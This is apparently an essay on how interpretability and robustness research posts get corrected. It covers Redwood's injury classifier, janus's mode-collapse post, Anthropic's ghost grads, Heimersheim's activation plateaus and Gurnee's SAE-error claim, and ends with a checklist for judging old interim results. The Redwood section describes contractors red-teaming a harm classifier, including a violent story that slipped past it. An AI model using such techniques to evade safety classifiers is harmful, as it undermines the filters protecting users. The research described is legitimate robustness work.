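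Another commenter argued that Redwood should have compared contractors using the editing tool with contractors looking for failures without it. Redwood had instead used random sampling as the baseline. It calculated that finding a failure cost about $8 with the tool and about $10,000 by labelling random examples, so the tool seemed to make the search about 1,000 times cheaper. But contractors who were deliberately looking for failures would beat random sampling even without the tool.

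Redwood ran that comparison and published a follow-up, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, on 17 September 2022, a little over four months after the original post. Daniel Ziegler (dmz), the paper's first author, wrote in the follow-up that the first post's tone had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. Adversarial training had neither reduced the rate of random failures nor eliminated the worst failures.

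The tool turned out to make contractors about twice as fast at finding weak examples, most of them borderline injuries. The revised paper has the exact times:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.5 times |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes | 1.7 times |

Even "twice as fast" slightly overstated the speedup. In the comments on the first post, the Redwood researcher had guessed the tool made attacks about ten times faster. The team still thought the tool would help more with blatant injuries, but had only an anecdote to support this. Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, had used the tool for about 40 minutes to write a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the story a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to let it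 through.

The follow-up also gave reasons to doubt the doubling in attack times. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-made examples as harmless, though most contained an injury. It had evidently learned little from the adversarial examples. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier becoming more likely to flag text in the contractors' style, which would not protect it from a different kind of attack.

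dmz did not present any of this as proof that adversarial training fails. The model was small, the contractors had been told to aim for low scores and so had written borderline cases, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. Someone asked why the project was over if the team had so many ideas for improving it. dmz answered that most of the changes would mean starting again from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks.

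Redwood added a notice to the top of the original post, calling its tone "overly positive" and linking to the follow-up. It added a second notice halfway down, above some conceptual claims that it no longer fully stood by. It left the rest unchanged, including the claim that the tool made finding failures about 1,000 times cheaper. The notice at the top does not identify the weak claims, so a reader has to open the follow-up to learn that the 1,000-times claim is one of them.

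The paper's abstract changed as well. The first version featured the fall to 0.003%, while the revised one instead gives the attack times with and without the tool. Ziegler and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS later that year. They express no regret in it, but someone who reads only the paper will still get the right numbers.

Many people seem to have seen the correction. The follow-up has a score of 143 on LessWrong and the original has 142, which suggests that the two posts got similar attention, although scores reflect votes rather than visits. The notice also appears at the start of BlueDot Impact's *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training*, an audio version of the original post for people taking the organization's courses.

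Over a year later, Habryka, who had questioned the result from the start, reassessed the follow-up for the LessWrong Review, the forum's yearly look back at older posts. Habryka had been very glad to see it, and thought that Redwood had changed its approach considerably and had not made a similar mistake since. One commenter found the follow-up's new tone a little unfair to what the team had achieved, arguing that an unfinished task is not necessarily a failed one.

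### A model trained in a different way

The second case began with a mistake about somebody else's model. In early November 2022, a researcher who writes as janus posted *Mysteries of mode collapse*, based on work done at Conjecture. The original title ended with "due to RLHF". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards answers that would get high ratings. Mode collapse is a model's tendency to give almost the same answer repeatedly when many different answers would be reasonable.

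The post was mostly a collection of observations about text-davinci-002, a publicly available OpenAI model. Janus had moved the hypotheses and proposed experiments to another draft. When asked whether bugs are real, the model nearly always replied that there was no one answer. When it was asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, its answers were strongly skewed towards 97, whereas those of the older model davinci were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

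Janus also tried changing a few words in the middle of an answer and letting the model continue. The model usually returned to nearly the same ending. Raising the temperature setting makes a model's choice of words more random, but at 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense.

These observations were sound, but OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus heard this from several credible, unnamed sources and announced it on 19 November, less than two weeks after posting. Before posting, Janus had spent months talking to dozens of people about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected. Janus thanked some people at OpenAI in the post, and may have assumed that people who seemed likely to know would have pointed out the mistake.

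On the day of the correction, janus found a sidenote that had been on OpenAI's website all along, explaining that the public models came from a "similar but slightly different" method. Quick feedback from colleagues hadn't caught the error because they shared the assumption. A careful reader can spot a weak baseline in the post itself, but finding this error required checking a fact that everybody thought they knew.

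OpenAI later explained that it had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It used RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003.

To correct the post, Janus cut the last three words of its title, added a long section headed "Important correction" at the top, and announced the correction to the forum in a separate post. Janus left the body unchanged and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it described RLHF as the training method of text-davinci-002.

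The instruction is harder to follow than it sounds, because some of the post's references to RLHF concern other models, to which it does not apply. One is a summarizer that OpenAI had deliberately overtrained, which produced the same template for every summary, typos included. Another, from an anecdote by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, is a model rewarded for positive text that learned to end every story with a wedding party. Readers have to keep track of which model each paragraph is about, and anyone who skips to the section on random numbers will still find janus asking why RLHF made text-davinci-002 so biased.

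The correction also left the cause uncertain. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated answers came from a mix of earlier models. If OpenAI trained some of those models with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have acquired its behavior by training on their answers, and the old title would be partly right.

### Testing the corrected claim

In March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture tested whether RLHF made mode collapse worse, now that both kinds of model were available. They measured variety by entropy, which depends on the probability p that a model gives to each possible answer:

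H = −Σ p log₂ p

A model that chose evenly among the 101 integers from 0 to 100 would have an entropy of about 6.7 bits. If it gave 97 a probability of 70% and divided the rest evenly among the other 100, the entropy would be about 2.9 bits.

The strong preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF. On one prompt, the base model, which had neither kind of extra training, had the lowest entropy of the three. Four other prompts showed no clear pattern.

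The researchers also repeated one of janus's strangest examples, a story about an attorney hired by a chatbot, in which the narrator kept leaving early. The older davinci model behaved much the same way, and the narrator left in six of its first ten attempts. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's output less varied.

They suggested that RLHF might do less damage than expected because developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model's probabilities, which should preserve some of the variety. Training a model to imitate chosen answers usually involves no such penalty.

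The researchers then had to correct the test as well. They had first used davinci as the base model, but commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built the two newer models from code-davinci-002. The researchers added that model, thanked the commenters in the text and conceded that one result was weaker than they had hoped.

A commenter also argued that entropy was the wrong measure. Someone who asks text-davinci-003 for a few poems soon notices how alike they are, even when the individual words vary. A model can have several plausible next words at every step and still end every story at a wedding. The researchers replied that they had not meant to deny that mode collapse exists, and agreed that it was hard to measure. They also noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, released after they wrote their post, contained an example of RLHF making a model more confident in fewer answers.

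So the test undermined the claim that RLHF is especially to blame, but it did not settle the question, because it covered only a handful of prompts and nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how the models differed.

The researchers observed that the original explanation, which linked mode collapse to RLHF, had stuck by then, and that several posts written since the correction took it for granted. One forum exchange shows how this could happen. A writer cited janus's post as evidence that RLHF changes a model's expectations about the world in unintuitive ways. A reader objected that the post was about text-davinci-002 and was therefore evidence about imitation training. The writer replied that the post's section on earlier work also mentioned mode collapse in RLHF models.

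The writer's point was valid, and janus also makes it in the correction. But the evidence in that section is a summarizer deliberately trained too hard and a second-hand story, which is much less than a reader would expect from the citation. A reader who knows about the correction can still rely on the post for more than it supports.

The announcement has a score of 71 and the later test has 95, but the links to *Mysteries of mode collapse* are more informative. About 40 later posts and comments link to it, and all but four date from the day of the announcement or afterwards. Janus's quick correction was therefore in place before most of the people who followed those links arrived. If the correction had taken a year, most of them would have found the wrong title and no warning.

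### Anthropic's ghost grads

Anthropic corrected its advice on dead features, the features in an SAE that never activate. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had reset them during training, a remedy it called resampling.

In the January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton recommended a new technique, ghost grads, which they said worked "significantly better". To see why dead features need help, suppose that a feature's input is −3. An SAE normally turns any negative input into zero, and a small change to −3 still gives zero, so training gets no hint about how to improve the feature. An exponential function turns −3 into about 0.05, and a small increase in the input makes the output larger. Ghost grads uses this function for the dead features only:

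1. The SAE reconstructs the activation x as usual, which leaves an error r.
2. The dead features produce a second output, g, using the exponential function.
3. The method scales g to half the length of r.
4. It computes the squared difference between r and g, rescales this to match the ordinary reconstruction loss, and adds it to the total loss.

Training then pushes the dead features towards whatever the live ones don't explain. Jermyn and Templeton found that few features stayed dead, and often none did. SAEs trained with ghost grads did at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live features. Ghost grads roughly doubled the compute required, but the researchers thought this could be worthwhile because more than half the features in a very large SAE could be dead even with resampling.

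A month later, in Anthropic's February issue, their colleague Tom Conerly reported a bug in the code, which had treated every feature as dead for the first part of training, so ghost grads had been acting on healthy features too. Fixing the bug made the results worse. Conerly also clarified how confident the team was in the technique. It had helped one-layer language models a lot, but early experiments on larger models showed little difference, and the team did not really understand when or why it helped.

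If the January results came from the code with the bug, as seems likely, a researcher who correctly implemented the January description would have been using a different and possibly worse method than the one that produced them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to replicate ghost grads that year and found that it did worse than resampling. The bug may explain this, but the two teams' set-ups also differed in other ways.

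In the March issue, Anthropic reported that after other changes to its training, including bug fixes, it no longer saw meaningful improvements from several techniques it had previously recommended. It maintained that the techniques had been real improvements to the process it was using at the time. In April, Anthropic described the new process, which it said used neither resampling nor ghost grads. Fewer than 1% of its features were now dead at the end of training, and neither technique seemed to reduce the loss.

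The team thought its most important change was to the sparsity penalty. Previously, every direction had a fixed length of 1, and the penalty depended only on how strongly each feature activated. Now the directions could have any length, and the penalty multiplied each feature's activation by the length of its direction. But the team had not tested every change separately, so it could not say exactly which ones had made ghost grads unnecessary.

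The January claim may well have been true of the small models and training process it was based on. It stopped being useful because the baseline improved, which can happen to any recommendation of one method over another. Nobody could have found this error by checking the January experiment more carefully, because finding it required knowing what the team was doing three months later.

Anthropic added a line to the January note saying "Our views on ghost grads have changed" and referring readers to the March update. Conerly's February note has the same line, and a list of other training tips in the February issue has a similar one about two more techniques.

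The pointers are easy to see and clear, but they have no date and give no reason. A reader who follows the link learns to stop using ghost grads but must find the April issue to learn what to do instead, because in March the team only promised to publish its new process later. It is unknown how many readers followed the pointers.

### Which readers each kind of notice reaches

The three teams used different combinations of notices, and each kind misses somebody.

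| Kind of notice | Who used it | Who is likely to see it | Who is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the top | Redwood, janus | Anyone who opens the post | People who read it earlier |
| Changed title | Janus | People who see the current title in a list or search result | People who know the old title from a citation |
| Separate post | Redwood, janus | Regular readers of the forum at the time | People who arrive years later, unless the old post links to it |
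| Pointer to a newer note | Anthropic | Anyone who opens the old note | People who read it earlier, and the reason is lost on anyone who does not follow the link |

The notice at the top is the most useful kind of correction for someone who finds a post years later. A separate post is better for people who have already read and believed a claim, because they have little reason to open the original again. Redwood and janus did both, which took more effort but reached both groups.

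Unlike most corrections, a changed title can reach people who never open the post. Many readers must have learned the claim "mode collapse due to RLHF" from the title alone, and removing "due to RLHF" stopped others from learning it that way. But without the notice explaining it, the new title would have looked like a stylistic change.

The notices also differ in how much they explain. Janus explained what was wrong, how the mistake had happened and which observations still held. Redwood's notice describes a problem of tone, which could mean anything from slightly overconfident wording to a failed experiment. One more sentence, such as "adversarial training did not reduce the random failure rate", would have given most readers the information they needed. Anthropic's pointer is even shorter, but that matters less because readers of a technical tip probably want the latest version anyway.

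All three left most of the original text in place. There is a good argument for this, since comments and later posts respond to the original wording and would make little sense without it. Rewriting the text can also hide how serious a mistake was. But leaving it means that people who skim or search will find false statements in the body. For small errors, authors can avoid this by fixing the sentence and recording the old wording beside it. Anthropic did something like this in January 2025, when it told readers what an earlier version of a page had "incorrectly" stated. For a larger error, a short note next to each affected claim would work, as in Redwood's second notice.

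A copy of a post includes a correction notice only if the copy was made after the notice was added. BlueDot's audio version includes Redwood's notice, but a recording made in the summer of 2022 would not.

### Corrections that nobody announced

These cases cannot show how often authors correct their posts. Outsiders know about them, and about a later edit to the report on activation plateaus, because the authors announced them. Outsiders cannot count silent edits or private doubts.

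The three cases are also unlikely to be typical. Redwood's post had attentive readers who asked in the comments about the weakest parts of the result. Janus had contacts who knew how OpenAI trained its models, and Anthropic was still using SAEs every day, so it had to notice when a technique stopped helping. A trainee who has moved on to another job, and whose post drew two comments, has none of these advantages, so the same error could easily go uncorrected.

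Estimating how often authors correct their posts would require a random sample of old posts. Comparing saved copies with the current versions would reveal silent edits with fairly little work. Finding uncorrected errors would take much more work, because somebody would have to rerun the experiments.

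## When the follow-up study overturns the report

Somebody reran the experiments from one of the four reports labelled "interim", and one of the two main results largely disappeared. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Stefan Heimersheim, 2024) tested a theory about how language models compute. Heimersheim did the work at Apollo Research rather than in a training programme, with advice from Jake Mendel. The report went up on 5 July, and nine weeks later a follow-up that Heimersheim had advised on described the report's central comparison as flawed.

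The theory starts from superposition, in which features overlap. Each active feature then also produces faint traces of others, which could build up from layer to layer until they drown out the real signal. Toy models suggested that a network would need some form of error correction to prevent this, such as ignoring any feature below a certain strength. If so, a small random change to an activation should have almost no effect, because it spreads over thousands of features and leaves each one below the threshold. A change of the same size concentrated in fewer features should be more likely to cross it.

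### The two experiments

Heimersheim ran GPT-2 Small, an old public model whose activations have 768 numbers each, on ten-token snippets of web text. Heimersheim altered the last token's activation between the first and second layers, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The main measure was the KL divergence, which compares the old and new probabilities for the next token and is zero if they are the same.

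The plateau experiment had three steps:

1. Take a real activation from a snippet, and generate a fake one at random with the same mean and covariance as real activations. (Covariance describes which numbers tend to rise and fall together.)
2. Rotate each of them gradually towards another randomly generated activation, keeping its length constant.
3. Record the KL divergence at each angle.

Predictions from the real activations barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, whereas predictions from the fake ones began to change immediately. Heimersheim called the flat stretch an activation plateau.

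Each path in the directions experiment ran from a real activation to either the real activation from an unrelated snippet or a randomly generated activation. Heimersheim used the direction towards another real activation as an easy substitute for a feature direction, since two real activations should differ in only a couple of hundred features. The plateau ended sooner on these paths than on those towards random activations, as the theory predicted.

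To compare many paths, Heimersheim recorded the angle at which the KL divergence passed 0.5. With only two possible tokens, the divergence would reach about 0.5 if the probability of the more likely token fell from 90% to between 40% and 50%. The two conditions overlapped more on this measure than they appeared to in the plotted curves, and according to the report, the clear gap in the curves might be an optical illusion.

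Heimersheim had already avoided one bad baseline by matching the covariance of the random activations to that of real ones. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction chosen without regard to this affects the model far less, so almost any other direction would look sensitive by comparison.

### Lawrence's objection

The report asks, at the beginning and again at the end, for comments that identify mistakes or trivial explanations. A commenter called Lawrence argued that the results did little to support the theory. This was apparently Lawrence Chan, who had co-written the theory paper with Mendel and two others.

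Lawrence thought both results should appear, even without superposition, in any model that behaves correctly on ordinary text and reads information off along particular directions. Suppose a model is given the same exam question several times, after different sets of worked examples. The activations will differ slightly, but if the model gets the answer right each time, it can't be very sensitive to those differences. That would produce plateaus around real activations. Training doesn't require the same stability around fake activations, which never occur in the model's normal operation.

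The directions result would follow from geometry. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.036. A random push of length 10 therefore changes the reading along any one direction by about 0.36, while a push along that direction changes it by 10. Lawrence concluded that the experiments were a good check on the measuring technique but provided little evidence about theories of superposition.

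Heimersheim agreed that the experiments could not show whether superposition exists, which the report had assumed. But Lawrence had explained why a model should ignore small changes, not how it does so. Heimersheim had also tried altering the activation at the twelfth and last layer instead of the second, and the gap between real and random targets vanished. This suggested the gap arose in the layers in between, rather than when the model converted its final activation into probabilities. Some kind of error correction still seemed necessary to Heimersheim, though perhaps not the kind in the theory.

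The participants in this exchange discussed what the results meant and took the measurements as given. The report also thanks seven people by name for feedback on it or on an earlier version, and they apparently missed the flaw in the directions experiment too.

### Subtracting the original activation

Daniel Lee, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, described the flaw on 6 September 2024 in a forum post written with Heimersheim's advice. The paper version, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, followed in October. The problem is in how the report defined a direction:

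d = x_target − x_base

Here x_base is the original activation and x_target is the one it moves towards. Because the formula contains −x_base, a push along d removes some of the original as well as adding some of the target.

For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, the first for the strength of a feature in the original text and the second for the strength of a feature in some other text. The original activation is (4, 0) and the target is (0, 3), so the vector d from the original to the target is (−4, 3), which has length 5. A push of length 2.5 along d goes halfway, to (2, 1.5). This raises the new feature by 1.5 but also halves the original one. If the model's output depends only on the first number, it will change a lot, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to the second.

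Lee and Heimersheim's remedy was to use the difference between two other activations:

d = x₁ − x₂

If these are (1, 4) and (1, 1), then d is (0, 3), and a push of length 2.5 moves the original from (4, 0) to (4, 2.5). The original feature is unchanged, so an output that depends only on the first number stays the same. Real activations will rarely cancel this exactly, but x₁ and x₂ have no connection with the original text, so they should strengthen its features about as often as they weaken them.

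They compared five kinds of direction in GPT-2 Small:

| Direction | How to construct it | Subtracts the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Any direction, with no adjustment for covariance | No |
| Random difference | Random activation minus the original | Yes |
| Real difference | Another real activation minus the original | Yes |
| Random mixture | One random activation minus another | No |
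| Real mixture | One unrelated real activation minus another | No |

The random activations in the last four rows match the covariance of real ones. The report had compared the real and random "difference" directions. Lee and Heimersheim ran the comparison on about 2 million tokens, altering activations at a middle layer, and again found that real differences changed the output more than random ones. But both kinds of difference had larger effects than the corresponding mixtures, and real and random mixtures had nearly the same effect. They concluded that the subtraction had probably influenced the July result.

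Both conditions in the July experiment subtracted the original, so the flaw does not explain the gap between them by arithmetic alone. One possible explanation, which Lee and Heimersheim don't test, is where the paths lead. In the toy case, a push of length 5 ends exactly at the target, (0, 3). A push towards another real activation therefore ends where the model has a well-defined response to a different text, while a push towards a random activation ends somewhere meaningless. Mixtures would remove this difference because they don't lead to a real activation in either case.

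The new comparison also has weaknesses. It averages over all tokens, which can hide the shape of individual curves, and the July claim was about where each curve stops being flat. Daniel Lee (2024), in the forum version of *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, also suggests a benign explanation for the small gap. Subtracting an activation adds its features with a negative sign, and a negative amount of a feature may not represent anything in the model. When Lee altered an early layer and measured the change in late activations instead of predictions, subtracting the original made very little difference. So the correction removed most of the evidence for sensitive directions but did not show that they don't exist.

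### Two papers by trainees

The July report had also announced that Heimersheim would work on the project for the next three months with a team at LASR Labs. The team's four trainees, Jett Janiak, Chatrik Singh Mangat, Giorgi Giglemiani and Nora Petrova, had two papers online by 25 September.

One of them took the plateau result to larger models. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, chose pairs of prompts, A and B, and replaced A's activation after the first layer with a blend of the two:

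A + α(B − A)

Janiak and colleagues increased α from 0 to 1 in 50 even steps and measured how far the model's final activation had moved. For a dissimilar pair of prompts, "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the curve was flat, jumped, and was flat again. For a similar pair, about an old book giving off a cloud of "mist" or "dust", it was nearly a straight line. They think dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions, where small changes have little effect, while similar prompts share a region.

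The team then tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, which shows that the plateaus come from training and not just from the architecture. Subtracting A is harmless here because the paper doesn't claim that one direction is more sensitive than another. The team had seen similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, though later work did find plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

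The other paper, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024), tested whether SAE features could be used to build artificial activations that a model would process like real ones. It used two main methods. The simple one replaced each active feature with another that was active about equally often, and kept the same strengths. The structured one also roughly preserved the angles between the strongest feature and the rest.

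They pushed 1,000 real activations towards each kind of target, in up to 100 equal steps, and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest. On average this was step 41 for real targets, 43 for structured ones, 50 for simple ones and 52 for random ones. Structured activations therefore imitated real ones well as targets. They did worse as starting points, because the plateaus around synthetic activations were less pronounced than those around real ones. They also repeated the July plateau experiment and again found flatter surroundings for real activations than for random ones.

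However, every push went from the original activation towards a target, the design that Lee had criticized 19 days earlier. The trainees had presumably run most of their experiments by then. They altered an early layer and measured late activations, the conditions in which Lee had found that the subtraction mattered least, so their comparison of targets may be sound. Giglemiani and colleagues cite Lee's work for its findings on SAEs, but they describe the July report as having supported both of its predictions, without mentioning their own supervisor's correction.

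All of this work went well beyond an interim report. Lee and Heimersheim presented their paper at two NeurIPS workshops, one on scientific methods for understanding neural networks and the other on attributing model behaviour. The stable regions work appeared at the first workshop under a new title, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute*.

### What survived

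| Claim in the July report | Evidence by the end of 2024 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations sit on plateaus | The trainees found them again in GPT-2 and in larger models | Survived |
| Pushes towards real activations have more effect than pushes towards random ones | The gap nearly vanished with the better baseline | Much weaker |
| A direction towards a real activation is a local peak of sensitivity | This experiment used the same flawed directions | Much weaker |
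| Error correction explains the results | Lawrence's alternative remained possible | Open |

The plateau experiment also used directions computed by subtracting the original activation. But Lee and Heimersheim found that such directions make a real activation look more sensitive, so this flaw should have made the real activation's plateau harder to see.

In September 2024, Heimersheim added an edit beside the figure for the directions experiment, expressing less confidence in the result and explaining that baseline effects may account for much of the gap. The summary at the top still states that both predictions hold, so anyone who stops there will miss the correction. A 2025 edit links to the old notebooks, which approximately reproduce the results, but recommends newer code.

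### Where the plateaus come from

Heimersheim had told Lawrence that explaining why a model ignores small changes doesn't explain how it does so. In 2025, Heimersheim and a summer research fellow studied the mechanism in GPT-2 Large. They blended the activations of two prompts, as in the stable regions paper, and tracked the effect through the layers. Each layer after the change flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them.

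They then looked for the component responsible. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. They froze the output of one type of block at its average over all the blends, so it could not respond to the change. Freezing attention made little difference, but freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. Heimersheim later recalled being fairly confident that the MLPs were responsible, although attention contains a step that could in principle produce plateaus too. The detailed results come from a few example prompts in one model, so they are better evidence of where the effect arises than of how general it is.

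*Finding features in transformers*, a preliminary update from March 2026, also revisits sensitive directions, with better controls. It uses contrastive directions, each the difference between the average activations for two sets of matched prompts, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin. Its random directions are differences between unrelated activations, much like Lee and Heimersheim's mixtures. In three models, the plateau ended much sooner along contrastive directions than along random ones, while SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones.

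A trace of the old problem may remain in that comparison. Pushing an English activation from English towards Mandarin removes whatever English prompts have in common, which the original activation contains, and the random directions do no such thing. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), a paper by a trainee whom Heimersheim mentored, is less exposed to this problem because it allows for how sensitive each direction is by itself. It tests whether a mixture of two directions has to go further than either one alone before the plateau ends, and fits the equation

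(a/A)^p + (b/B)^p = 1

A and B are the pushes needed along each direction alone, and a and b are the amounts of each direction in a mixture that is just large enough. If p is 2, the directions have no advantage over their mixtures. A larger p means the model responds more readily to the individual directions. For contrastive directions in Gemma 2 9B, the median p was 2.3, compared with about 2.0 for random directions and random differences. Contrastive directions also had a p above 2 in five other models.

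The effect is real but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to go about 5% further than a single direction, compared with 41% if the thresholds were completely independent. The paper argues that the true figure is probably higher because contrastive directions only approximate the model's own features. SAE directions had a p of about 2.2, so by this measure they too seem slightly privileged in the model, despite their poor results in March. Heimersheim regards the result as a proof of concept and warns that searching for directions with the highest p finds pathological ones.

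### Why somebody found the error

Lee wanted to measure how strongly SAE features affect a model, not to check the July report for its own sake. That measurement required a fair baseline. SAE directions don't subtract the original activation, so comparing them with directions that do would have exposed the problem. Readers who were only judging whether the report was plausible had less reason to examine its formula closely.

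The test also took little work, because Lee and Heimersheim replaced one subtraction with another in a small public model and did not have to train anything. By contrast, nobody could properly check the 2022 SAE report's estimate of over 100,000 features without training new SAEs for longer. The July notebooks do not seem to have been public until 2025, but Lee could ask the person who wrote them.

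That was possible because Heimersheim was still working on the problem. The report's plan had committed Heimersheim to another three months on it, alongside four trainees who had time to run experiments. Lee thanks them for helpful discussions. Heimersheim has since left Apollo but still studies how models respond to changes in their activations. Like Anthropic with ghost grads, Heimersheim still needed to know whether the old result was right. If Heimersheim had stopped working on this in July 2024, the directions result might still be online without a warning.

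Lawrence's objection has been much harder to settle. Changing a baseline can't distinguish error correction from ordinary robustness, and *Finding features in transformers* still lists the question as future work 20 months after the report. The June 2026 paper acknowledges that plateaus might come from learned robustness rather than error correction.

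## How to judge an old interim result

Lee could ask Heimersheim about the July experiments, but someone who finds an old post years later usually has to work out alone whether the result still holds. Most of the checks take a few minutes, so it makes sense to start with the quickest.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look for notices and a changed title | That the authors have publicly changed their minds | That a post without a notice is sound |
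| 2. Read the comments and any later reviews | Objections, partial replications and the authors' replies | Whether an untested objection is right |
| 3. Follow the forum's list of posts that mention this one | Later discussion on the forum | Papers, and some forum posts too |
| 4. Search for a paper by the same authors | That the project finished, perhaps with different numbers | That a project without a paper is dead |
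| 5. Search for papers that cite the post | Retests by other people | What a retest found, unless you open it |
| 6. Compare the arXiv versions of any paper | Claims that the authors later dropped or weakened | Their reasons, unless they give them |
| 7. Run the code | Whether the same numbers come out | Whether the experiment was a fair test |

Steps 1 to 6 only reveal problems that somebody has already noticed and made public, so a flawed result that nobody checked again will pass all six.

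### Gurnee's claim about SAE errors

*SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, by Wes Gurnee (writing as wesg, 2024), is a good exercise because its measurement was right but its conclusion is now doubtful. Gurnee asked whether an SAE's errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. The post ends with plans for three further lines of work, though it does not have "interim" in the title. Gurnee thanked a funder for an early-career grant and mentioned no training programme.

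An SAE's reconstruction always differs a little from the original activation x. Call the distance between them ε. For each activation, Gurnee picked a random point at the same distance:

‖x_random − x‖ = ‖x_SAE − x‖ = ε

Gurnee then put each of the two into GPT-2 Small in place of x and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. Across 2 million tokens, for SAEs trained on the residual stream, the SAE's version changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random one, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the output of the attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

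Gurnee first checked some ordinary explanations. One was the shrinkage that Sharkey's review described, but shortening the original activation by the same amount hardly affected the predictions. Errors could also build up from token to token, but when Gurnee changed only a single token, the SAE's version still did more than twice the damage in almost every case. Gurnee concludes that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful to the model.

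But the first hypothesis on Gurnee's list was that the random baseline was a bad one. Gurnee imagined activations with 1,000 dimensions, of which the model uses only 500. A random change spreads over all 1,000, so about half of its squared length falls in dimensions the model doesn't use. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length. An SAE error that lies entirely within the 500 useful dimensions will therefore increase KL divergence about twice as much as a random change of the same length, even if nothing is wrong with the SAE. For this to produce a ratio of 4.5, the model would have to use only about 22% of its dimensions, or some 170 of the 768 in GPT-2 Small.

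### Working through the steps

In April 2026, two years after it was published, Gurnee's post had no notice, and its title still described the errors as pathological. The text matches a copy from May 2025, so there is no sign of a silent edit in that year. Anyone who stopped at step 1 would accept the claim as written.

The comments are more useful, but a reader may need to open the LessWrong version of a post to see them all. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* has 16 comments on LessWrong, but the Alignment Forum shows only one. One LessWrong commenter guessed that noise of equal size was "not a fair comparison, for some reason". Another quoted Gurnee's hypothesis about the baseline and asked whether that wasn't simply the answer.

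A third commenter thought the result might even be good news for SAEs, because if SAE errors lie along real feature directions, they should do more damage than random ones. The activation plateaus report tested much the same theory three months later. Gurnee liked the argument but doubted that it fully explained the result. Gurnee had compared individual reconstructions with 500 random changes each. Many did far more damage than the random changes, but many others did about the same, and the theory seemed to predict that every reconstruction would do far more. Gurnee promised follow-up experiments.

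Logan Riggs, a co-author of the 2023 SAE paper, had already tried a partial replication on other parts of GPT-2 Small and on Pythia-70M. At one layer, the random changes had a very large effect, contrary to Gurnee's result. Riggs had matched the angle of the change rather than its distance, and thought both results were probably correct. Riggs had not yet tested the residual stream, where Gurnee had found the large ratios.

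After reading all this, a careful reader would trust the claim less. They can't learn much more from the comments, because no commenter reran the main experiment with a better baseline.

Step 3 fails here because the Alignment Forum's list of posts that mention Gurnee's omits the retest by Lee and Heimersheim, even though the retest is also on LessWrong and cites Gurnee. The list's only entry is the activation plateaus report. A persistent reader could still find the retest by opening that report, noticing Heimersheim's edit about baseline effects and looking up where the worry came from.

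Searching for later work by Gurnee doesn't help either. Gurnee planned to check the baseline, try other SAEs, study when and why the errors occur, and develop training methods that would close the gap, but seems to have published no follow-up on any of these. By the usual signs this was a silent drop, though Gurnee may have done some of the work without publishing it.

Other people worked on all three questions, so a search limited to Gurnee's name would miss their work. Lee and Heimersheim studied the first. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper about what SAEs fail to capture, deals with the second. For the third, another team developed end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of just the activation.

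### What the retest found

Searching for papers that cite the post is the most useful step. Lee and Heimersheim reran Gurnee's comparison with the same kind of random change and got the same gap. When they used their mixtures instead, at the same distance from the original, the gap mostly closed, because less of each change fell in directions that don't affect the model.

At layer 6, SAEs of varying sparsity had nearly the same effect as mixtures of random activations, but Lee and Heimersheim found "considerable variance" between layers and did not explain it. Their comparison uses averages, so it also doesn't explain why some individual reconstructions did so much more damage than others.

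Much of this detail is lost by the time other researchers cite it. Lee and Heimersheim wrote in their results section that the effect of mixtures was generally closer to that of the SAEs, and in their abstract that the SAE errors are no longer pathologically high. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the effect "disappears" under the new baseline. Each is a tolerable summary, but a reader who saw only the last would not learn about the differences between layers. It is worth reading the retest itself, even when a later paper summarizes it in a sentence.

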